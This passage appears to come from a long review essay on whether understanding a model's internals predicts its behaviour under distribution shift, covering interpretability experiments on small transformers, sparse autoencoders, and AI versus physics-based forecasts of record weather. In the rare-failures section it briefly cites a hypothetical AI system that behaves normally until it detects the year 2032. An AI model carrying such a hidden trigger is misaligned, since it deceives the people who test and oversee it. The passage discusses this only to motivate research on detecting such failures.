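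Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the rule inside the models, using only familiar strings. They examined how attention heads divided their attention among the positions in a string at its end, where the model gives its answer. A position is a *violation* of proper nesting if the running count of opening brackets minus closing ones is negative there. For "())(" the count goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third position is a violation. In some heads, attention separated the violations from the other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Such a head keeps track of nesting, so the team guessed that a model with one would follow the nested rule.

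Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nested rule on the new strings. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nested rule.

A fair test has to compare this with easier ways to make the prediction. Li and colleagues used a score that gives the chance of ranking a random nested model above a random other one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each predictor that needed fitting used some of the models, and the scores come from the rest:

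| Information used | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available, the settings predicted the rule better than the heads did. When the settings were unfamiliar, they were almost useless as predictors, but the internal signs kept much of their value. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did as well as the nesting heads when a random forest combined them into a prediction, and using them requires no understanding of what a head does. The experiment therefore shows that a network's internals contain information about its behavior under distribution shift, but it gives little reason to think that a human-readable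 account extracts more of that information.

Researchers could also have easily run each model on the new strings to see how it behaved. Reading the internals is useful mainly when nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs to try or when trying them is dangerous. In those cases, researchers would also lack the resource this experiment relied on, a population of similar models whose behavior on the new inputs they had already measured.

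### Signs that are not causes

If models apply the nested rule through the heads that track nesting, disabling those heads should make them follow the rule less. Li and colleagues forced all the heads in each model to spread their attention evenly, then tested the models on the new strings again. The results differed between the two main types of nesting head. Models with *violation-detecting* heads, which always attend more to violations, did follow the nested rule less after the change. Models with *sign-matching* heads, which attend to violations only if the string ends on one and to the other positions if it doesn't, followed the rule more. The sign-matching heads had therefore been making models follow the nested rule less, even though the presence of these heads indicated that a model had the rule.

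This result held when the team sorted heads by their behavior on the new strings, but not when it sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings. In the second case, disabling either type of head tended to weaken the nested rule. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the new ones. A part of a network can change its role when the data shift, so any description of that part is less dependable in the conditions where people would want to rely on it.

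The usual tests would have missed this, because spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The size of that effect was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A researcher who disabled a head, saw no change on familiar data and concluded that the head didn't matter could be badly wrong about unfamiliar data.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. From sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main-clause auxiliary to the front, because here they are the same word. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In 59 of the models, at least one attention head attended especially to the main-clause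 auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did too. Having such a head is therefore an informative but far from decisive sign that a model follows the main-clause rule, and disabling the heads had almost no effect.

### Shorter proofs of accuracy

Unlike a prediction about new inputs, a proof is guaranteed to hold for every input it covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove lower limits on its accuracy. The networks were tiny transformers that return the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical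 as the lists get longer. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four, and each number added to the list makes the proof 64 times longer.

Someone who knows how the network works can group the lists. The network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to into its output, so its answer is correct if the largest number gets enough attention to outweigh the others. How it divides its attention depends on the last number in the list, so a proof can check only the worst list for each combination of largest number, last number and strongest competitor. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations. If the network answers the worst list in a group correctly, it must also answer the others correctly, so nobody needs to run them.

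The shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy because it has to count a whole group of lists as unproven even when only the worst list in it fails. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a limit closer to the true accuracy. This makes proofs a useful test of an explanation, because one that merely sounds right won't shorten the proof without pushing the limit far below the true accuracy.

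Structureless error is the main obstacle to using an explanation of a network's weights to prove how well the network performs. The explanation describes the weights as a simple pattern plus small leftovers, and the proof has to assume that the leftovers combine in the worst way. If there are 100 leftovers of 0.01 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. These worst-case errors accumulate through the network until the proof guarantees almost nothing. The problem is already difficult for a one-layer network that finds the largest number, and a large language model has vastly more leftovers and no agreed definition of a correct answer for most inputs.

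### Estimating rare failures

The worst case is often far too pessimistic because random errors mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of AI, gives up the certainty of a proof and looks for good estimates. The stated goal of its *Competing with sampling* is to learn more about a network's outputs from its weights than from the same amount of random testing.

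Reading a network's internals would help most with rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, a company that tests it on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a network that never fails. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that such failures matter because a distribution shift can make them common. His example is a system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No random sample of today's inputs would reveal the problem, but the mechanism for checking the year would already be in the weights.

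The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests a method that calculates how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a network's layers. The paper reports that the method outperforms sampling on simple neural networks with random weights, especially for rare outputs. Its estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, using about as much computing power as sampling N inputs. In the example above, that would mean estimating the one-in-a-million failure rate with about as much computing power as 10,000 tests.

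Random weights are an easy case because they have no learned structure, such as a mechanism that checks the year, for an estimate to overlook. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies trained language models with one to four layers and compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular rare token. *Activation extrapolation* fits a simple distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculates how much of it would lead to that token. *Importance sampling* tries inputs that are more likely to produce the token and corrects for having favored them. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which relies less on the internals, did best.

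The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a long-term plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm, without waiting for one to appear in a sample, and then train the model to reduce that probability. This remains a research goal. In a broad survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioral tests miss.

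### Explanations that stop working when the data shift

For large language models, researchers have relied heavily on *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. People label the entries, for example "past tense" or "legal language", by looking at the text that activates them. Since the dictionary is learned from the model's activity on a particular collection of text, it may not suit other text.

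*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why a dictionary trained on one kind of text can fail on another. A layer's internal numbers form a point in a space with many dimensions, and for any one kind of text the points spread out mainly along a limited set of directions, which the dictionary learns. A different kind of text, such as another language, makes the model use different directions, and the dictionary can't represent what lies outside the ones it learned.

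A flat plane is enough to show the size of the effect. Suppose all the points for familiar text lie on one line through the origin, and the dictionary contains only that line. If new text rotates the line by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a share of the squared size of the activity equal to

sin²θ

When the model's direction has rotated 10 degrees away from the dictionary's, the dictionary misses 3% of the activity. It misses 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees. Lim and colleagues prove that, in many dimensions, the avoidable loss grows with the square of the distance between the dictionary's directions and the ones the model now uses. A large shift can leave most of the model's activity unexplained even though the labels look the same as before.

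Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that rotates the dictionary toward the new directions and then adjusts its entries. It needs examples of the new text but no labels or further training by gradual adjustment. In tests on several language models, the repaired dictionaries identified the features that affected the output as well as or better than dictionaries retrained on the new text. The repair keeps the same entries active for the same inputs, but they caution that an entry's meaning or effect may still change. The repair also works only after the shift has happened and examples have been collected, so it gives no advance warning about conditions the model hasn't yet encountered.

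Practical tests of sparse autoencoders have been disappointing. Probes like the ones that recovered forces from the orbit networks can also detect, for example, whether a user's request to a language model is harmful. One reason to build such probes from dictionary entries that match human concepts is that they might survive distribution shift, since a concept like harm should matter in any kind of text. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues compared these dictionary probes with ordinary ones under four difficult conditions: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels and shifted data. The dictionary probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes on the raw numbers were better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and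 the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. In 2026 Lim and colleagues still cited the weakness on shifted data as an open problem.

One possible reason is that the dictionaries don't contain the units the network uses. In most networks nobody knows what those units are, but in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model each layer's output is by design a sum of contributions from 8 known neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving it the right dictionary size and number of active entries. They then compared each neuron's true direction with the closest dictionary entry, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. The average was only 0.47, on the same kind of text the model was trained on. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.71.

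Some researchers have returned to studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explaining ordinary language models with neurons takes no more units than explaining them with autoencoder entries. Using neurons avoids the mismatch that Lim and colleagues describe, because neurons are part of the model and don't depend on which text a researcher used to build a dictionary. What a neuron responds to can still change with the data, just as the attention heads that Li and colleagues studied changed roles.

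## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting provides the largest direct comparison of understood and opaque systems. Physics-based and AI models forecast the same places at the same hours, and the outcome is known within days. Climate change also creates a natural distribution shift. As Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*, heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. AI models therefore often have to forecast temperatures higher than any in their training data for that place and month.

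### How the two kinds of model work

The usual physics-based benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide on 137 levels and calculates step by step how air, heat and moisture move between them. Many important processes, such as the updraft of a thunderstorm, are smaller than a cell, so the model uses *parameterizations*, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of clouds or turbulence from average conditions in the cell. Developers tune constants in these formulas so that the results match observations. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) lists parameterized convection, limited resolution and systematic biases among the weaknesses of physics-based models. HRES is still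 an understood system because its developers know what each formula represents, even though not all of it follows from the laws of motion.

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks with no equations of motion built in. GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this using its own prediction as input. Training adjusted its weights to reduce its squared errors on past weather. Such a model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, while HRES needs a supercomputer.

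The AI models nevertheless depend on physics-based ones. They learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since the mid-20th century. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave many gaps, which ECMWF fills by *data assimilation*, in which a physics-based model makes a short forecast and a program corrects it toward the observations. If the forecast for a cell is 30 °C, a thermometer there reads 32 °C, and both are equally trustworthy, the corrected value is 31 °C. Cells without a thermometer get their values from the model and from observations elsewhere. Most AI models also start each new forecast from a state produced by data assimilation, although *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) mentions the first ones that work directly from observations. So an AI model that beats HRES doesn't show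 that forecasters could do without physics-based models.

### Errors that grow with the margin of the record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on record-breaking weather. They defined the heat record for each grid cell and calendar month as the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, so a mild January day can break a heat record. They defined cold and wind records similarly. They then looked for values beyond these records at two times a day in 2018 and 2020, over all land except Antarctica.

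The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is counted for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands. Even so, heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the cases examined, so average scores contain almost no information about them.

Over the whole year, all three AI models forecast wind better than HRES, and GraphCast and FuXi also forecast temperature better at most *lead times* (how far ahead a forecast is made). For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. This pattern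 looks as if the AI forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. The equations in HRES apply to 42 °C as well as to 38 °C, while a network essentially interpolates between past weather patterns. By this account, the AI models have a milder form of the problem seen in the nearest-neighbour predictor for falling bodies, which can't return a distance longer than any it has stored.

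### Why even a perfect average fails on records

Other researchers object that even AI models that can extrapolate would have shown much the same pattern on the test. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, and judging it only on days that turned out extreme penalizes it for doing so.

Suppose that on 100 days the weather maps look the same three days ahead, and nobody can tell these days apart. The temperature then turns out to be 34, 36, 38 or 40 °C, on 25 days each. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 37 °C. A second forecaster exaggerates and always says 40 °C. If the local record is 37.5 °C, their typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) are:

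| Days used to judge the forecasts | Always 37 °C | Always 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 2.2 °C | 3.7 °C |
| The 50 days that broke the record | 2.2 °C | 1.4 °C |
| The 25 days that broke it by at least 2 °C | 3.0 °C | 0 °C |

The exaggerated forecast is much worse overall but more accurate on record days, because selecting only those days excludes all its false alarms. The perfect average forecast is 2 °C too low on the average record day and 3 °C too low on the days that broke the record by the most. Its shortfall grows with the margin even though the forecast has no upper limit. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, in any given forecast situation, an ideal average forecast underpredicts the outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold can't reduce the shortfall.

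HRES is a single simulation of one possible future, so it keeps extremes that an average would smooth away. Wessel and colleagues compared it with the average of many physics-based simulations from the same center. When a heat record occurred, HRES predicted a higher temperature than that average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. Since both forecasts come from physics, at least part of the disadvantage in forecasting records comes from averaging rather than from neural networks.

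Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by choosing cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, rather than cases in which one occurred. This removes the main bias, because when a good forecast of the average is 41 °C, the outcomes should average 41 °C whether or not that is a record. HRES still had smaller errors, although far fewer cases remained. It also did better when the team counted false alarms along with missed records. So the selection effect can explain why the AI errors grow with the margin, but it doesn't account for all of HRES's advantage.

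### Which data count as the truth

The comparison also depends on which record of past weather the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with cells about 31 km wide. HRES starts from a newer and finer reconstruction, HRES-fc0. To avoid penalizing a model for the differences between the two, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES outperformed those too.

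The ERA5 and HRES-fc0 datasets often differ on which cases are records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues examined how much this matters by repeating the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. They kept the same forecasts and the same ERA5 heat records, and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors. For forecasts two days ahead, the typical errors were:

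| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

These versions of the AI models started from ERA5, and each kind of model does better against the data it started from, so neither dataset gives a neutral comparison. For heat, the reversal persisted when the comparison included only cases in which HRES and an AI model had both forecast a record, the same restriction as in Zhang and colleagues' check. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors whichever dataset was used to define the records or measure the errors. This makes wind the better evidence for a physics advantage, though the selection effect applies to it as well.

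In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the disadvantage that averaging gives the same three AI models. They turned each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on what tended to happen after similar forecasts from that model. In the example above, a forecast of 37 °C would become a 50% chance of a record. They then scored the probabilities on all days, including those without a record. GraphCast's forecasts contained more information than HRES's about every kind of record tested, at every lead time from one to ten days.

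This measures what a forecaster could get out of a model, because the probabilities were calculated from the same year they were tested on. The main results also treat ERA5 as the truth. Biegert and colleagues report a follow-up on records in 2022 in which HRES and three AI models started from the same data and were scored against it. HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead at longer ones. This is a fairer comparison of single forecasts, and it supports a narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

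### Forecasting the range of outcomes

A forecaster can avoid the problem of averages by giving probabilities. Weather centers do this with an *ensemble forecast*, a set of forecasts for the same time. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the chance of a record is about 20%. ECMWF's ensemble runs 50 physics-based simulations with slightly different starting conditions. AI ensembles add randomness of their own. Accurate AI models can lack the "butterfly effect", the growth of tiny initial differences, as *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

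In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues published a comparison of how ECMWF's ensemble and two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, forecast heat over land in 2022. They defined records much as Zhang and colleagues had, but separately for each hour of the day in the forecasts. All the models started from ECMWF's operational data, and HRES-fc0 served as the ground truth.

They also included a corrected version of the physics ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw output. For each grid cell, they used the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 to fit a short formula that shifts and rescales the ensemble's average, adjusts it for the season and changes its spread. This formula is an interpretable model, so the corrected ensemble is a simple hybrid.

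| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges in the first column of results cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The score includes all days without a record, so a model can't improve it by overstating the chance of a record.

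The raw physics ensemble missed many records completely. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of the 50 simulations made 36 hours earlier or any of those made 12 hours earlier. However, the corrected ensemble missed no more records than the AI models did. Most of the misses therefore came from biases and too narrow a range, which a few fitted constants per cell can correct.

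The percentage of missed records can also mislead, because an ensemble can miss fewer by spreading its members more widely. The corrected ensemble partly did this, forecasting records about 40% more often than they occurred. WeatherNext 2 forecast them at almost the right rate. Both AI models kept a clear lead on the Brier score, which is stronger evidence for them than the percentage of missed records.

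Checking the forecasts against thermometers produced the same ranking but a smaller gap. At 5,778 weather stations, 62–63% of heat records were above every member of the raw physics ensemble, and 50–52% were above every member of the AI ensembles. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and by 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead. All the models do worse at stations, probably because a forecast for a grid cell can't match the temperature at one point in it.

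The results were mixed when forecasts were checked against ERA5. The physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time three days ahead, but the AI models scored better for records half a day later. An older AI model trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern to the two newer ones, clearly beating the physics ensemble when checked against ERA5 but performing worst of all the models tested when checked against HRES-fc0. AI models learn the peculiarities of the reconstruction they train on as well as the weather. Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable than ERA5, and the station results support this view. Their study covers only temperature and a single year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

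### Records broken by a wide margin

A temperature 0.1 °C above the old record hardly tests extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues, also in October 2026, measured each record's depth, which is its margin over the old record divided by the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extremes. If the old record is 40 °C and the month's highest temperature typically varies by 1.5 °C from year to year, 43 °C has a depth of 2. They compared ECMWF's ensemble with four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score covers both the chance and the size of a record and, like the Brier score, counts every day.

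Two days ahead, with ERA5 as the truth, the AI models beat the physics ensemble by 18–34% on heat records of any depth and by 55–62% on records deeper than 2. Only 28 cases of heat in the whole year were deeper than 2, and the physics ensemble gave such heat about eight times the probability its actual frequency justified. The AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms, which is useful. But on those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics ensemble's. The AI models' overall lead therefore doesn't show that they can predict an unprecedented heatwave when one is coming, or refute the idea that they fail outside their training range.

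Cold records are better evidence of that. There were 203 cases at the same depth and lead time, and WeatherNext 2's error in the part of the forecast beyond that depth was about half the physics ensemble's. These cases may come from only a few cold spells, though.

For wind records of all depths combined, three of the four AI models did better than the physics ensemble at every lead time. Their advantage shrank for deeper records and longer lead times, and ten days ahead two of the three were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble at a depth of 2. The third, ArchesWeatherGen, did better at every depth and lead time. The fourth model, GenCast-mini, which is deliberately small, was worse than the physics ensemble at every depth.

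Rankings again changed with the reference data. Against HRES-fc0, the three AI models trained on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics ensemble when all heat records were counted, but mostly did better on records broken by larger margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that some of the AI models' gain at larger margins may be an artifact. The record thresholds come from ERA5, and the physics ensemble has a slightly different climate, which could make it seem to forecast too many large-margin records.

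### A review with a different verdict

In November 2026 Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. They conclude that AI models are mostly better at forecasting temperature extremes within the historical range and the paths of tropical cyclones, but that physics-based models are still better at forecasting records. The review disagrees with the October studies partly because it excluded preprints, including all the tests of AI ensembles described above. Only a handful of the 73 papers deal with records, and almost all of those evaluate single forecasts from models trained on squared error. Messori and colleagues mention conflicting unpublished results and say they would not be surprised if AI models made further gains.

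For the probability of record heat, the October studies are the better guide, because they test the kind of forecast that weather services use for warnings. The review's conclusion is better supported for the strength of an event. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and in one place the temperature fell 13.8 °C in 10 seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. High-resolution physics-based simulations did, though not at full strength. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast fronts typically move, which would have helped them predict its timing but made it harder to predict what was unusual about it.

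The review's clearest agreement is on hybrid models. During the floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful warnings of 400 mm of rain up to 3 days ahead when a global physics-based model supplied the conditions at its edges, and up to 8.5 days ahead when the AI model Pangu-Weather supplied them.

### Taking strong storms out of the training data

A record in one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so a global model can forecast it without going beyond its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data.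 To create gray swans for others, they removed data from times with tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, either anywhere in the world or in one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

In the 2024 preprint of the study, all versions of the model were similarly accurate for global weather, so ordinary scores would not have revealed that the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. According to envfluids, the researchers' lab website, the model can't forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, though training on strong storms in one part of the world seems to help it forecast them elsewhere.

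This experiment is better evidence of a limit on extrapolation than the errors on record-breaking events are. The versions differ only in their training data, so neither averaging nor the choice of reference data can explain the gap between them. However, the experiment used one fairly early AI model, and nobody has reported repeating it on the newer ensembles. Messori and colleagues cite a simpler precedent from 2019, in which a neural network learned to reproduce a well-known three-variable model of chaos almost perfectly. When the researchers removed one region of the chaos model's behavior from the training data, the network did very poorly in that region.

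The rain that fell on Dubai in April 2024 supports the other half of the result. It was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. A later study by the same group, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined how AI models handled it. According to Messori and colleagues' summary, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. The study attributes this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data and calls it *translocation*. This form of transfer requires a comparable storm to have happened somewhere, while a physics-based model needs no example.

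### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. On the 41 storms from 2025 for which they could compare all the models, the AI model WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's physics ensemble about 90% of the time, and an operational version of GenCast, another AI model, beat the physics ensemble 78% of the time. The study doesn't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms, because the team chose storms that had occurred and the score uses only ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm.

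Both AI models underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble's peak winds were within 10% of the reference on average. But the AI models preserved the tendency for stronger cyclones to have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88 in the reference data. WeatherNext 2's training scored each quantity at each location separately, so it didn't explicitly require this relationship. The realistic correlation makes it unlikely that the network treats wind and pressure as unrelated, though it doesn't show how the network calculates a storm.

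The weak winds may come largely from the training data. ERA5 makes cyclones too weak, and the AI models' storms resembled ERA5's even though their developers had trained them further on HRES-fc0. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a Google model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that also learned from a database of cyclones. It predicts intensity better than specialized regional models such as HAFS, a physics-based system with a far finer grid, and its track forecasts have a lead-time advantage of more than a day over the best global models. The US National Hurricane Center has received its forecasts since June 2025. Its success suggests that the earlier models underestimated intensity more because of the physics-based reconstruction they learned from than because neural networks are generally unable to represent strong storms.

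## Physical realism and forecast skill in weather and climate models

An AI model can forecast well without behaving like the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested AI weather models for physical realism by training networks to work out past weather from present weather and by measuring how fast tiny errors grow. The models failed both tests, and the changes that made them more realistic also made their forecasts worse.

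### Predicting the past

The team trained one network on ERA5 to predict the weather 24 hours later, and an identical network to predict the weather 24 hours earlier. Each network repeated its 24-hour step to predict further. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and "backcasts" for 6.5 days. A prediction counted as useful while its pattern of highs and lows about 5.5 km up, measured as departures from the seasonal average, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real pattern.

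Physics suggests that useful backcasts should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the air, so a calculation that runs backward has to magnify them. Heat spreading along a metal rod is a simple case. A ripple in the rod's temperature shrinks over time according to

A(t) = A(0) e^(−κk²t)

where A is the height of the ripple, κ is how readily heat spreads, and k is larger for shorter ripples. Going backward reverses the sign in the exponent, so every ripple grows, including those that come from measurement or rounding errors. If an error 10 cm long doubles with every hour into the past, an error 1 cm long doubles every 36 seconds, and after one hour it is about 10³⁰ times its original size. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of a simplified atmosphere backward, the results blew up almost immediately.

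The other test was whether the AI models reproduce the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. In the AI models, small errors grew at the same slow rate whatever their size. If the real atmosphere worked this way, every tenfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by the same number of days, without limit.

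### Training data without the small scales

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both failures to *coarse-graining*, the removal of small or fast processes, or of whole variables, from the training data. ERA5's grid cells are too large to show individual gusts or most clouds, and AI models typically learn to forecast in steps of 6 to 24 hours.

To test this explanation, they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half for forecasting and half for backcasting. The training data contained either all the variables or only the slow ones, at intervals of 1, 5 or 10 of the time steps used to solve the equations. The published growth rates imply these doubling times for a tiny error in the slow variables, if one unit of time in Lorenz 96 represents five days:

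| System | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The equations themselves | about 4 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, 1-step intervals | about 3 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, 1-step intervals | about 27 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, 10-step intervals | about 30 hours |

The network with the most complete data behaved much like the equations, with fast error growth and backcasts that blew up. But its error in forecasting the slow variables was about seven times that of the network with the coarsest data. All 12 networks were trained to minimize squared error, so the tendency of such training to produce averages can't be the main reason that AI models lack the butterfly effect.

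Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead in a single step. With the 24-hour version, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour version, small errors grew quickly and spread from small scales to large ones, as they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment. The 1-hour version must run 48 times to reach two days, while the 24-hour version runs only twice, so accumulated errors may explain part of the lost skill. The 1-hour version also becomes unstable near the poles and adds small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, so some of its error growth is an artifact. In Lorenz 96, short steps alone did not produce fast error growth, as the third row of the table shows.

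Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain the trade-off by arguing that a network can learn the average effect of small-scale processes on large-scale weather from large-scale data alone. It therefore doesn't have to simulate those processes, whose errors would quickly spoil the forecast. A physics-based model with a finer grid represents more of them directly, which makes its calculation more accurate but also adds more fast-growing errors. They also argue that backcasting works because coarse-graining removes much of the friction and mixing that makes weather irreversible. If so, forecasts should outlast backcasts by more in the tropics, where irreversible processes are stronger. For winds about 10 km up, forecasts lasted 1.9 times as long as backcasts in the tropics and about 1.4 times as long farther from the equator.

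Greater physical realism doesn't necessarily improve forecasts a week ahead. The study also led Hassanzadeh and colleagues to a new hypothesis about predictability, that large-scale weather may be much easier to learn when the data leave out the small scales. They argue that earlier estimates of how much data forecasting requires therefore need revising. One such estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed a method that looks for a past day resembling today, much like the nearest-neighbour predictor for falling bodies. The researchers reached their hypothesis by changing the training data and observing the results, without examining any network's internals. However, to isolate the cause, they relied on Lorenz 96, a system whose equations are known.

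### Testing climate models on a warmer ocean

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing physics matters most for long climate simulations. A climate model estimates how the statistics of weather would change under conditions such as higher levels of carbon dioxide (CO₂). In *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that the historical record contains only one slow change of this kind, in which several influences varied together. A network trained on that record may learn correlations that fail in a different climate.

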